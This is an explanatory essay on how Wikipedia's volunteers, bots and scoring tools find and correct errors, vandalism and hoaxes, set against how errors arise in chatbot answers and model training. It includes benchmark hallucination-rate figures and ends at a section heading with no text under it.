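# What Wikipedia's experience shows about correcting errors in AI-generated knowledge

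## How an open encyclopedia corrects errors, and how AI answers differ

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers have written since 2001. It has more than 300 language editions, each with its own editors and rules. Almost anyone can change almost any page without giving a name or showing a qualification, and mistakes get in all the time. Wikipedia relies on other volunteers, helped by software, to find and remove them, usually after readers can already see them. Since 2022 these volunteers have also had to deal with text from language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce new text in answer to a request. Language models write fluently but sometimes present false statements as fact, an error known as hallucination. People now ask chatbots many of the questions they used to look up in an encyclopedia, so Wikipedia's 25 years of correcting errors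 are relevant to finding and correcting errors in AI-generated text.

### The path of one false sentence

In 2005 Wikipedia's article on Dmitri Mendeleev, co-creator of the periodic table, described him as the fourteenth child in his family. Michael Gordin, a Princeton historian of science who had written a book on Mendeleev, noted in a review for the journal Nature that he was the thirteenth. This error is useful to follow because it is small and plausible, and only someone who knew the subject would spot it.

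Suppose someone puts that sentence into the article today by opening the page for editing, changing one word and publishing the change. Every reader then immediately gets "fourteenth". The software also adds the change to the page's edit history, the public record of every version with the account and time of each change. Anyone can compare two versions to see which account added which words, and when.

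Patrollers, who check new edits and new pages soon after they appear, may see the edit first. They work through a running feed from the whole site, while bots undo the crudest vandalism automatically. A patroller has perhaps a few seconds for each edit, which is enough to notice obscenities or blanked paragraphs but probably not a changed birth order. Watchlists offer a better chance of catching it. Any registered editor can mark pages to follow, and the software lists each change to them. With luck, somebody who cares about the history of chemistry has the Mendeleev article on their list, sees the number change, and wonders where the new one came from.

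An editor can revert a false edit, which means undoing it by restoring an earlier version of the page, in a click or two. The false version stays in the page's history, where few people will read it. It can still be useful there, because an editor who now distrusts the account that made the edit can look up everything else that account has changed.

The correction usually stands. If the first editor puts "fourteenth" back, by custom the two editors discuss it on the article's talk page. On English Wikipedia, the burden of proof is on whoever wants to add or restore a statement, so the first editor has to provide a source. If the two cannot agree, they can bring in others through a noticeboard or a formal request for comment, but they should not keep reverting each other. English Wikipedia limits each editor to three reverts on a page in 24 hours, and an administrator may step in sooner. Administrators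 are volunteers, chosen by other editors, who can delete pages, block accounts, and lock an article for a few days while people calm down. They do not settle factual disputes in that role, so the editors still have to work out on the talk page how many older siblings Mendeleev had.

Wikipedia settles these arguments by its own rule, verifiability, which requires that readers be able to check a statement against a reliable published source. An editor who has seen the family's papers in an archive but can't cite a published source loses to an editor who cites a decent biography. So where the biographies are wrong, an article that follows the rule will be wrong too.

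The neutral point of view rule requires articles to represent published views fairly and in proportion, which matters when good sources disagree. If most biographers count thirteen and one serious biographer counts fourteen, the article can give the majority's number and mention the other. Editors decide by consensus how the rules apply in each case. They are supposed to weigh arguments rather than count votes, so one well-sourced argument should outweigh five preferences. In practice, the outcome depends a good deal on who takes part, and on a quiet page that may be two people.

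Wikipedia's founders deliberately chose to publish articles first and check them afterwards. Their earlier encyclopedia, Nupedia, required each article to pass a seven-step expert review before release, and it finished about two dozen articles in about three years. On Wikipedia, a reader who spots a mistake can fix it immediately and see the fix appear, which draws in far more people. However, some readers see false statements before anyone has checked them.

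Some systems compromise between publishing edits immediately and reviewing them first. In 2005, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales planned to mark good versions of articles as "stable" and collect later edits on a separate live copy. German Wikipedia adopted a similar system, which by default shows readers the last version that an experienced editor has looked over. English Wikipedia holds edits back only on a small number of troubled pages.

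### How accurate the result is

Gordin's review was part of the best-known test of Wikipedia's accuracy, which Jim Giles reported in Nature in December 2005 under the title *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*. The journal's news staff chose topics from across the sciences and sent subject experts 50 pairs of entries, each with one from Wikipedia's website and one from Encyclopædia Britannica's. The experts looked for factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements without knowing which entry came from which site, and 42 of them returned usable reviews.

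The staff then counted 162 problems in Wikipedia, about four per entry, and 123 in Britannica, about three per entry. Each encyclopedia had four serious errors, such as a misinterpretation of an important concept. The Mendeleev entry was the worst, with 19 errors in Wikipedia and 8 in Britannica.

The following March, Britannica's editors set out their objections in *Fatally Flawed* (2006) and demanded a full retraction. They pointed out that the entries on Dolly the sheep and Stephen Wolfram came from old yearbooks, and the one on ethanol from an edition for students, rather than from the encyclopedia itself. One reviewer received only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids, then marked it down for omissions. The "article" on the aldol reaction combined two entries, using linking words that Nature's staff had apparently written.

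The editors also complained that the journal had accepted its reviewers' claims without checking them. One reviewer had counted "Crotone" as a misspelling of an Italian town's name, although the US government's board on place names prefers that spelling. Other marked errors were matters of taste. The reviewer of the entry on the Haber-Bosch process wanted a chemical equation, but Britannica thought a description in words was enough for a general reader. Britannica also argued that a third more errors is a large difference, and that the journal had misrepresented its own numbers by claiming that Wikipedia "comes close".

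Nature (2006) responded the day after Britannica published its rebuttal, and retracted nothing. Its editors said they had compared websites, and that the yearbook and student texts were what Britannica's site had returned for the chosen topics. In a few cases they had used excerpts, from both encyclopedias, to keep the lengths comparable. They acknowledged that they had not checked the reviewers' claims, but argued that the reviewers did not know which encyclopedia they were reading, so any mistakes they made should have affected both equally. They added that Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the points raised.

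The blinding argument is a good defense of the reviewers, but it doesn't cover what the staff did before the reviewers saw anything. A reviewer who gets an introduction instead of the whole article will report omissions even in a blind test, so the count against Britannica is probably somewhat too high. But even if Britannica was right about every point it disputed, more than 60 of its 123 reported errors would stand, and its editors had no reason to check Wikipedia's 162 and remove the doubtful ones.

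The comparison is more reliable than the absolute numbers. *Nature's Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica Analysis*, a short blog post, reported that the two encyclopedias' error counts tended to rise and fall together from topic to topic (a correlation of 0.574). Perhaps some topics are harder to write about, or some reviewers were stricter. Strict reviewers would have little effect on the comparison, because each reviewer marked both texts, but a figure like "four errors per entry" would depend partly on how strict the reviewers were. The test also did not measure the quality of the writing, which several reviewers found poor in Wikipedia, or the speed of updating, which the information scientist Michael Twidale considered Wikipedia's greatest strength.

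All this happened when Wikipedia had fewer than four million entries in all languages. Later comparisons have been narrow. In February 2007 the German computing magazine c't closely evaluated 56 search terms in German Wikipedia and three commercial encyclopedias, and found no more errors in Wikipedia than in the others. Researchers at Harvard Business School compared Wikipedia with Britannica again in 2012 and 2014, but they measured bias rather than error. They found Wikipedia significantly more biased and attributed this more to the length of its articles than to slanted editing.

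Nobody seems to have repeated the blind expert test across the sciences with Wikipedia anywhere near its present size. The science communicator Jonathan Jarry said in 2024 that almost every science paper on Wikipedia's reliability still cites the Nature comparison, although such a test dates quickly. A fair summary is that Wikipedia's science entries were somewhat less accurate than Britannica's in 2005, and that no comparable figure exists for today.

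### Three kinds of AI-generated knowledge

"AI-generated knowledge" can mean a chatbot's answer, a stored document written by a model, or what a model has learned in training. What happens to an error depends on which of these contains it.

If a chatbot wrongly describes Mendeleev as the fourteenth child in his family, most people would have no reason to doubt it. Someone who knows better can object, and the model will usually correct its answer, but only in that conversation. The next person to ask gets newly generated text, which may or may not repeat the error.

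A stored document is a text that a model has written and someone has saved, such as a help page, a company report or an encyclopedia entry. Many people can read the same words, and someone with editing access can correct them as they would correct human prose. How well errors get corrected depends largely on who has that access and whether anyone keeps a record of earlier versions. Wikipedia contains some model-written text, though English Wikipedia's editors restricted it in 2026.

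What a model has learned in training is the hardest of the three to correct. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the model, and these contain no separate statement, such as "Mendeleev was the fourteenth child", that someone could revert as on Wikipedia. The developer can train the model further, replace it, or have it look things up before it answers, but any of these will change many other answers as well. If a developer copied the Mendeleev article for training during the hours when it was wrong, the later revert corrects Wikipedia but not the copy.

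Everyone who looks up Mendeleev on Wikipedia reads the same public article, so a reader who fixes an error fixes it for the rest. A chatbot generates a new answer each time, so a thousand people who ask it about Mendeleev get a thousand separate answers, some of them wrong. Usually only one person reads each answer, and catching an error in it helps nobody else unless the company behind the chatbot collects the complaint and acts on it. Some answers do reach more readers, because people post their chats and a search engine can show one generated summary to many visitors.

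### How often current models guess

Some of the most current figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall that the firm, which is independent of the model makers, runs on leading models. The questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. A model may answer or decline. The firm reports accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and separately a "hallucination rate", whose name invites misunderstanding. It is the share of the questions a model could not answer correctly on which it guessed. Partial answers and refusals count in the total but not as guesses:

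hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

A rate of 50% therefore does not mean that half of a model's answers are false. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly in October 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). That leaves 42 questions in every hundred. Its hallucination rate was 11%, so it gave a wrong answer to about 5 of those 42 and a partial answer or none to the other 37. The same arithmetic for three models tested by late October gives this:

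| Model and effort setting | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |

The accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's model, is calculated from its net score of 48, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The model answered more questions correctly than either Gemini model but gave more than three times as many wrong answers as Carbon.

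OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 50% in October as well, at maximum effort. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did worse at 59%, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from 17 November. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra was second in accuracy, behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. If it got about two thirds of the questions right, in line with the other leaders, it answered roughly one question in five wrong.

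The test's questions are hard, so someone asking a chatbot everyday questions should meet fewer errors than the table suggests. The October version is harder than the previous one because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. The test also measures recall, so a chatbot that searches the web before answering may do better or worse. The figures can't be compared with Nature's four errors per entry either, because Nature counted errors in whole articles rather than in answers to single questions.

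The hallucination rate matters a great deal for correction, arguably more than accuracy does. When Wikipedia's editors have found nothing reliable on a point, the article usually leaves it out or marks a doubtful claim "citation needed". When a model guesses, its false statements can look just like the true ones around them, and often the only person who could notice is the user, who asked because they did not know the answer.

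## Vandalism, bots and patrollers

Wikipedia's editors use the word vandalism for deliberate damage, such as obscenities, gibberish or a page wiped blank. Much of it is easy to recognize, but a person or a program still has to check for it. *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019), a paper about a scoring service, reports that English Wikipedia receives about 142,000 edits a day and all the language editions together receive 290,000. At ten edits a minute, which is fast even for people looking only for blatant damage, volunteers would need 483 hours of work every day to check all 290,000.

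Software checks edits before people do. Before an edit is public, an edit filter compares it with patterns that experienced editors have written, such as common obscenities, and can block it. On English Wikipedia, a bot called ClueBot NG then scores the edits that get through, usually in under a second, and reverts the worst within about ten seconds. Patrollers then review edits, often using tools that list suspicious ones first. Editors who have the page on their watchlists may see the change when they next log in. After that, correction depends on readers, most of whom have never edited anything.

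The false sentence about Mendeleev would probably get past both the filter and the bot, because "fourteenth" is an ordinary word that often appears in good-faith edits.

### How ClueBot NG scores an edit

Christopher Breneman and another volunteer built ClueBot NG in 2010. Earlier bots used lists of rules and banned words and caught only 5% to 10% of vandalism, according to *User:ClueBot NG*, the operators' Wikipedia page about the bot. Those earlier bots also made a lot of mistakes, because most banned words have a proper use somewhere in an encyclopedia.

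ClueBot NG learns from a large collection of edits that people have sorted into vandalism and constructive work. For each word, the software counts how many edits of each kind added it. It combines these counts into a probability that a new edit is vandalism, which words typical of constructive edits can lower and words typical of vandalism can raise. It does the same for two-word phrases. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, then combines these results with many other statistics about the edit to produce a single score between 0 and 1.

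The bot then needs a threshold, the score above which it reverts an edit. Its operators set a maximum false-positive rate, which is the share of good edits that the bot may wrongly treat as vandalism. The software then tests thresholds on human-checked edits that weren't used in training, and picks the one that catches the most vandalism without exceeding that rate.

A few simple rules can still stop the bot from reverting an edit. It doesn't revert editors who are on a whitelist or who have many edits and few warnings. With some exceptions, it also reverts the same person on the same page only once a day, so an editor reverted by mistake can make the edit again, but so can a vandal.

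### The argument over false positives

The threshold depends on how many good edits the community is willing to lose, and editors argued about that at length during the bot's trial in November 2010 (Wikipedia, *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2*, 2010). Breneman started with a false-positive rate of 0.5% and soon halved it to 0.25% after objections. Stepheng3, an editor who had looked through hundreds of the bot's edits, explained why even 0.25% was not small. If 10% of edits are malicious and the bot catches 60% of them, about one revert in 28 hits a good edit. At 2,500 reverts a day, that affects about 90 people a day.

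Most of these people were newcomers with fewer than ten edits. Stepheng3 thought an experienced editor would shrug off a mistaken revert, but that someone whose first contribution was removed after three seconds was unlikely to come back. Breneman replied that nobody had shown that all such newcomers leave, and that the bot freed patrollers for other work. One unregistered editor who had been wrongly reverted found the warning harsh, and had not reported the mistake because the process looked too daunting. Complaints were therefore a poor guide to the number of mistakes, but Breneman's 0.25% came instead from a test on edits that people had checked.

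Another editor, Peter Karlsen, wanted the false-positive rate cut to 0.1%. Breneman resisted because a bot that caught little vandalism would make no real difference to patrollers, but raised the threshold about two hours later. At the new setting, the bot made no mistakes on the 963 good edits in its test set, and Breneman put the false-positive rate at about 0.1%. The test was too small to show that, because a bot with a true rate of 0.25% would still have had roughly a one in eleven chance of making no mistakes. Breneman had said beforehand that the set was too small to calculate the threshold properly. The operators later tested on more edits, and 0.1% became the bot's standard setting.

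Karlsen also pointed out that if the stricter threshold halved both the false positives and the vandalism caught, the same share of the bot's reverts would be wrong as before, and that share is what people notice. Whether this happens depends on how much the threshold reduces each.

### What two thresholds do to 100,000 edits

According to ClueBot NG's user page, the bot catches about 40% of vandalism when set to a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and about 55% when set to 0.25%. If 5% of 100,000 edits are damaging, there are 5,000 bad edits and 95,000 good ones. This example assumes for simplicity that all the damage is vandalism.

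| | False-positive rate 0.1% | False-positive rate 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging edits reverted by the bot | 2,000 | 2,750 |
| Good edits reverted by the bot | 95 | about 238 |
| Share of the bot's reverts that are wrong | 4.5% | 8% |
| Damaging edits left for people | 3,000 | 2,250 |

Karlsen's worry doesn't apply here, because the stricter setting catches about a quarter less damage but makes less than half as many mistakes. The difference between the columns is more useful for choosing a setting than either column alone. Going from 0.1% to 0.25% removes 750 more damaging edits but also about 143 more good ones, or one good edit for every five extra damaging ones. At the stricter setting, the bot removes one good edit for every 21 damaging ones. These figures don't determine which setting is better, because someone who thinks mostly of readers might still accept the looser one, while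 someone who thinks of newcomers might not.

The actual number of good edits reverted should be lower in both columns, because the figures leave out the whitelist and the other rules that stop reverts. The example also assumes that 5% of edits are damaging. If only 1% were, there would be far fewer damaging edits to catch and slightly more good edits to revert by mistake, so nearly a third of the bot's reverts at the looser setting would be wrong.

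Neither setting greatly reduces the number of edits patrollers would have to read. The bot removes two or three thousand, but the damage it missed is scattered among some 97,000 others. Checking all of those at ten edits a minute would take over 160 hours.

### What happened when the bot stopped

ClueBot NG went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days to weeks at a time. In *When the Levee Breaks* (2013), R. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker used these outages as a natural experiment, comparing how long damaging edits lasted with and without the bot.

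While the bot was down, edits took almost twice as long to be reverted. A significantly smaller proportion of edits were reverted during that time, but other editors and tools later reverted the ones that had been missed. So in those outages, losing the bot mainly delayed reverts.

That is reassuring about the volunteers, though perhaps only up to a point. They can put in extra hours for a week or two, but the outages don't show whether they would have kept it up for a year. The study also measures reverts, so damage that nobody noticed is missing from both sides of the comparison.

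### How many readers saw the damage

How long damage stays up is only a rough measure of its harm, because a minute of nonsense on a popular page does more harm than an hour of it on a page that nobody opens. In *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007) therefore counted how many times people viewed an article while it was damaged.

This was harder than it sounds, because Wikipedia's old traffic logs no longer existed. The researchers had a sample of requests from April and May 2007 and worked backwards from it:

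views per day then = views per day now × (site's traffic then ÷ site's traffic now) × (number of articles now ÷ number of articles then)

For an article with 1,000 views a day in April 2007, the method gives an estimate of 298 a day in June 2004. It assumes that each article's popularity relative to the others stays roughly the same, which is fine on average but would miss a sudden surge in views of an article about someone in the news.

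"Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia" identified damage by looking for edits that restored an earlier version exactly and whose comments mentioned vandalism or showed the use of an anti-vandalism tool. By this measure, about 5% of all revisions up to October 2006 were damaged. Of an estimated 51 billion page views since September 2002, 188 million, or 0.37%, were of a damaged page. In October 2006 the figure was 0.67%. The rate had grown exponentially until the middle of that year, then dropped sharply as bots that repaired vandalism came into wide use. Part of the measured growth occurred because editors had become more likely to label their repairs.

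Editors repaired 42% of incidents within one estimated view, before anyone was likely to have seen them. But 11% lasted beyond 100 views, and 0.06% (1,260 incidents) lasted beyond 10,000. In the worst case, someone deleted the whole text of the article "Message", which stayed blank for 35 hours and about 120,000 views. The article was Google's first result for "message", but people edited it only about once every 19 days. The researchers found essentially no correlation between how often people read an article and how often they edit it, so a large audience does not guarantee that anyone will fix the page.

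The true amount of damage was probably somewhat higher. Three judges checked a sample of reverted revisions by hand and found that the automatic method had flagged some harmless ones and missed more than a third of the damaged ones. Correcting for both errors would raise the count of damaged revisions by about a quarter. The corrected count would still leave out damage that nobody had reverted by the end of the period.

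The judges also sorted 308 incidents by type, and an incident could have more than one type. About 53% contained nonsense, 28% offensive text and 20% misinformation, such as a changed date or a "not" in the wrong place. The judges found it much harder to agree on misinformation than on nonsense. At least one judge saw misinformation in 126 incidents, but all three saw it in only 28. They took a minute or two to look things up, far longer than a patroller spends on most edits.

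A later study of English Wikipedia, published in the volunteers' newspaper, The Signpost (2009), found the same split between quick and very slow repairs. The median time to correct vandalism had fallen to four minutes, but some subtle vandalism lasted for months or even years. Many errors can be long-lived even with a median of four minutes, because the slower half of repairs can take any amount of time without changing the median.

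### Scores that editors could dispute

Karlsen had suggested in 2010 that ClueBot NG's network would be more useful inside a patrolling tool, where a person confirms each revert and the threshold can safely be looser. ORES made this use much easier. Halfaker led its development at the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia's servers. Anyone could send ORES the number of an edit and get back the estimated probability that it was damaging, and volunteers could build that score into any tool. By the time of the paper, ORES had 110 models for 44 languages. Separate models estimated whether an edit was damaging and whether its author meant well, because patrollers wanted to treat a beginner's mistake differently from an insult.

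A patroller needs a different threshold from a bot. Halfaker and Geiger give a setting for English Wikipedia that catches 75% of damaging edits and flags 8.7% of good ones. Applied to the 100,000 edits above, it would flag about 12,000, of which 3,750 are damaging. A bot that reverted all of them would undo more than 8,000 good edits. The setting works well for patrollers, who can leave the good edits alone and would need 20 hours to check the flagged edits, compared with 167 for all 100,000. They would still miss 1,250 damaging edits unless they had time to check edits below the threshold.

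Because the scores were public, people without training in machine learning could find out where the scores were wrong. On Italian Wikipedia, the editor Rotpunkt set up a page for false alarms, and within hours patrollers had begun sorting them by theme. One group consisted of corrections to the verb "to have". The model treated "ha" as laughter, a common sign of English-language vandalism, but in Italian it means "has". The developers took "ha" off the list of informal words for Italian, left "hahaha" on it, and released a model that made clearly fewer such mistakes.

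Other editors complained that ORES was too hard on people without accounts. The developers tested this by having the model score edits again as if unregistered editors had made them all. The type of model then in use flagged nearly all of the edits as damaging, while an alternative type could still tell good edits from bad. The developers used the finding to fix the problem. The flaw mattered because, as Halfaker and other colleagues had reported in 2013, the tools that editors used to reject contributions were among the key causes of Wikipedia's trouble in keeping newcomers.

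A volunteer on Spanish Wikipedia wrote PatruBOT, which automatically reverted every edit with an ORES score above a certain level, and set that level far too low. Editors asked the ORES team why ORES rated their edits poorly, and it took the team a while to learn that the bot existed. The Spanish editors collected the bot's mistakes on a wiki page, discussed them, and agreed that it should stop until someone fixed it. An administrator then blocked its account. In 2018 another bot, SeroBOT, took over the job with a higher threshold. Both bots used the same scores, so the editors had changed how many mistakes they would accept. They did this without the Foundation's help and without needing to know how the model worked.

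### Newer tools and what they count

The Wikimedia Foundation has since developed "revert risk" models, which estimate how likely an edit is to be reverted. In 2026 it was preparing one for everyday use on Wikidata, its database of structured facts. It has also built Automoderator, which automatically reverts suspected vandalism and lets each community set how readily it does so. Automoderator could help smaller language editions most, because they often have no volunteer who can write and run a bot like ClueBot NG.

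In *What is the efficiency of Automoderator in countering vandalism on wikis?*, the Wikimedia Foundation plans to judge Automoderator by comparing how long readers are exposed to vandalism before and after a community switches it on. Language models may eventually help too. A language model could in principle detect that a new date contradicts the rest of the article, which ClueBot NG's word counts cannot do. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) mentions a system that helps editors spot vandalism, but lists it among preliminary research and prototypes.

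A better detector of this kind might get little credit under the Automoderator plan, because the plan counts an edit as vandalism only if its author is new, with fewer than 15 edits, and a different editor reverts it within 12 hours. A companion plan by the Wikimedia Foundation (2023), on who does the reverting, allows 24 hours. Both definitions are sensible for obvious damage, which people find quickly. But an edit that made Mendeleev the fourteenth child would not count under either definition if nobody noticed it until the following week.

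## False statements planted as tests, and hoaxes

Counts of reverts leave out errors that nobody noticed, so a few people have added false statements to Wikipedia and timed how long the corrections took. Hoaxes, which are invented falsehoods presented as fact, are useful in a similar way, because once editors expose one, they can look up how long it lasted.

### Thirteen errors under one name

In 2004 a writer for the technology site Techdirt challenged a journalist who distrusted Wikipedia to put a mistake into it and see what happened. The journalist dismissed the idea, but Alexander Halavais, who then taught at the State University of New York at Buffalo, tried it. He made 13 false changes to 13 articles under the name "Dr. al-Halawi", supposedly a visiting lecturer in law at Oxford. Some were easy to check, such as the claim that Disney's *The Rescuers Down Under* had won an Oscar for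 film editing. Others were quite believable, such as the claim that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse for four years.

According to a post by CommerceNet, Halavais meant to wait a couple of weeks and then fix any errors that editors had missed. Editors removed all 13 in less than three hours.

Halavais's test mostly measured how quickly editors deal with a careless vandal, because all the errors came from one user. An editor who became suspicious of one edit could find the other 12 in the account's record in about a minute.

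### Thirty-six errors about philosophers

P. D. Magnus, a philosopher at the University at Albany, tried to avoid this problem in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008). In November and December 2007, Magnus added 36 short false statements to 35 articles, nearly all of them biographies of philosophers. Magnus added them without logging in, apparently a few at a time, and tried to make them hard to link to one another.

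Magnus published a list, *Fibs in the Wikipedia*, of every statement and what happened to it. Within 48 hours, editors had reverted 15 of the 36, marked three "citation needed", and left the other 18 unchanged.

Kent Anderson's summary of the study, *48 Hours on Wikipedia* (2008), gives a median response time of 2 hours 15 minutes, and about twice that for articles that were not high-profile. These figures cover only the statements that got a response. If the 18 that got none are included, the median is at least about two days.

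Some patrollers still connected the statements, though Magnus had tried to hide the link. One of them removed the statements about Carl Gustav Hempel, Michel de Montaigne and Thomas Aquinas within 44 minutes, in the order Magnus had added them. At least six of the 15 reverts came from someone who had already removed another of Magnus's statements. Excluding those six, editors reverted nine of 30 statements, or 30%.

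That low figure is compatible with Halavais's 100%, because noticing one of his 13 errors was enough to expose the rest. If an editor had a 30% chance of noticing each error, independently of the others, the chance of noticing at least one would be 1 − 0.7¹³, or about 99%.

The editors who removed Magnus's statements did not need to know that the statements were false. One deleted an invented nickname for Martin Heidegger as "undue weight to trivial assertion". Another removed a claim that Michel Foucault had painted pictures of the Eiffel Tower, then sent a standard warning about missing sources. Some fairly striking false claims survived the two days, including that Salomon Maimon died from a dueling wound and that Jeremy Bentham, as a child, wrote dialogues between a boy and a wise tiger.

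Luck also helped editors catch one false statement. Magnus had written that David Hume had a career in wrestling, and nobody questioned it for 52 hours. Then a vandal filled part of the article with obscenities, and the editor who cleaned up marked the wrestling claim "citation needed" two minutes later.

Editors dealt with 17 statements in the first 22 hours and only one more in the next 26. The magazine PC Pro had seen a similar pattern in 2007, when its staff added 20 errors in two rounds. Editors caught all but three, most of them very quickly. The magazine concluded that an error that survives the first day is much more likely to last, because by then finding it depends on readers rather than on people who review edits.

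In *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*, Magnus (2023) repeated the test and reported "surprisingly similar results", although English Wikipedia had since adopted the tools ClueBot NG and ORES, which might have raised hopes of improvement. Magnus calls the original method crude, and it could have missed a modest improvement. Still, the result is not very surprising, since tools that look for typical signs of vandalism may do little about a sentence like "He raised orchids", which Magnus had written about Norman Malcolm.

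### The objection to planting errors

Anyone who read the Douglass article while the errors were in it took part in an experiment without agreeing to it, and volunteers had to remove the errors afterwards. CommerceNet admired the speed of the repair but called vandalizing Wikipedia this way "a terrible idea". Halavais later became a vice president of the Association of Internet Researchers, which presents itself as an authority on research ethics. In Silicon Valley Watcher's *A reader writes internet research ethics org appoints a wikipedia vandal*, a reader found that appointment absurd and said the errors might have lasted much longer if Halavais had hidden the address they came from.

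The testers tried to limit the harm. Halavais planned to fix any errors that remained, and PC Pro's staff corrected the articles they had edited. Magnus chose small claims about dead people. A false statement about a living person can do real damage. For four months in 2005, Wikipedia's biography of the journalist John Seigenthaler falsely linked him to the Kennedy assassinations.

These precautions also limit what the tests can measure. A two-day experiment can't tell us about errors that last for years. Researchers can't simply plant more errors either, because, as Anderson points out, editors would connect them and react faster and more harshly. The best evidence on long-lived errors comes from people who planted false statements with no intention of removing them.

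### Twenty-one thousand hoax articles

Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied 21,218 English Wikipedia articles that were entirely hoaxes, about people, places or events that never existed. Someone created each article, a patroller looked at it, an editor flagged it as a hoax, and editors deleted it after a discussion. The researchers measured how long each hoax survived from the patroller's check to the flag.

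Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour, 92% within a day, 94% within a week and 96% within a month. One in a hundred, or roughly 200 articles, lasted more than a year. The longer a hoax had lasted, the more likely it was to keep surviving. One that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year.

To find out why some hoaxes lasted, Kumar and colleagues took 301 that had survived at least a month and had at least five views a day. They compared these with hoaxes that patrollers had caught and with real articles from the same days.

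| | Real articles | Hoaxes that lasted | Hoaxes caught at patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 71 | 134 | 105 |
| Median number of links to other articles | 12 | 11 | 0 |
| Mentioned in another article before creation | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Created within an hour of the author registering | 3% | 25% | 60% |

Lasting hoaxes look much like real articles, only longer, but the pages around them differ more visibly. The articles that a lasting hoax linked to were less likely to link to one another, perhaps because it is hard to invent something that fits naturally among real subjects. For 24% of these hoaxes, the first mention elsewhere on Wikipedia appeared less than an hour before the article, compared with under 5% for real articles. Often someone without an account had added that mention, and the researchers suspect it was the hoaxer preparing for the article.

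The researchers then tested whether people could tell hoaxes from real articles just by reading them. They paired 64 lasting hoaxes with 64 real articles of similar appearance and asked paid raters to pick out the hoax in each pair without searching the web. The raters were right 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They tended to suspect short articles with few links. They were wrong two thirds of the time about an invented Malaysian television channel, and nearly two thirds of the time about Better Made Potato Chips Inc., a real company.

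A classifier, a program trained to tell hoaxes from real articles, got 86% of the same pairs right. It had an advantage over the raters because it could also use the author's history and the links between other articles, which they could not see. When the researchers restricted it to the article's appearance, its accuracy fell to 47%, no better than guessing. This was expected, since they had matched the articles on appearance, but it means the raters got something out of the text that the program could not.

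The program also found a hoax that had been on Wikipedia for almost seven years, an article on Steve Moertel, supposedly an American popcorn entrepreneur born in Cairo. An editor confirmed that it was a hoax and deleted it. On a test set in which half the articles were hoaxes, a version of the program was right 92% of the time. Hoaxes are far rarer than that on Wikipedia. If one article in a thousand were a hoax and the program misjudged 8% of both hoaxes and real articles, it would flag about 80 real articles along with the one hoax, and someone would have to check them all.

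As Moertel also illustrates, the 92% that editors caught within a day is a share of only the hoaxes that somebody eventually found. Nobody knows how many remain undiscovered, and any that do would lower the true share.

### The silver mine at Kashin

In 2022 Yifan, a Chinese fantasy novelist, was looking for ideas on Chinese Wikipedia when he came across an article on the great silver mine of Kashin. Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed* reports that the article described one of the largest mines in the world, opened by the medieval Russian principality of Tver. Rachel Cheung of Vice, quoted in *Single-handedly undermining Wikipedia* (2022), described a version in which peasants discovered the mine in 1344 and more than 40,000 slaves and freedmen worked there. The article also covered the soil's composition and how the workers refined the silver.

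Yifan looked at Russian Wikipedia to learn more. Its articles on the same subjects were much shorter or did not exist, and some of the people in the Chinese versions did not appear at all. He then followed a footnote about medieval mining techniques to an article about modern automated mining. He asked Russian speakers to check other references, and they found that some of the cited pages and editions did not exist. Kashin is a real town, but it never had a silver mine.

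In June 2022 Yifan published his findings on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. An editor known as Zhemao had written the mine article and more than 200 others, most over the previous ten years. The longest was nearly the length of a novel. It described three Tatar uprisings that never took place and included a map that Zhemao had drawn.

Several things had kept readers from detecting the hoax. Zhemao kept writing new articles to fill gaps in the old ones, so a reader who checked one against another would have found that they agreed. Many of the details were true. The footnotes looked scholarly and sometimes named real works, such as Sergey Solovyov's 29-volume history of Russia, but Zhemao cited a Chinese translation of it that does not exist. A Chinese reader would usually have needed Russian and a good library to check a footnote.

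Zhemao had also built up a reputation. She claimed to have a doctorate from Moscow State University and a Russian husband, and she used at least four other accounts to support her work, posing in one as a doctoral student at Peking University. Early in 2022, a veteran editor gave her an award. By then she had the long editing record that Kumar and colleagues found typical of people who write real articles, and her subjects were mentioned often elsewhere, in many cases because she had added the mentions herself. A classifier like theirs might well have failed to flag her articles.

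In an apology that June, Zhemao said she was a housewife with no higher degree who was fluent in neither Russian nor English. She had put Russian sources through translation software and made up whatever she could not understand. She then had to invent more to support what she had already made up. Volunteers blocked her accounts and deleted most of the articles within the month. They also had to check her changes to more than 300 articles, and were still doing so a month later.

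For years, the editors of Chinese Wikipedia checked that articles had proper sources and were not obviously copied, and Zhemao's passed. They did not normally check whether an obscure source supported the text. Doing so took a reader who was curious enough about one mine to spend time on it and who could find people who knew the right language.

### Errors that nobody is looking for

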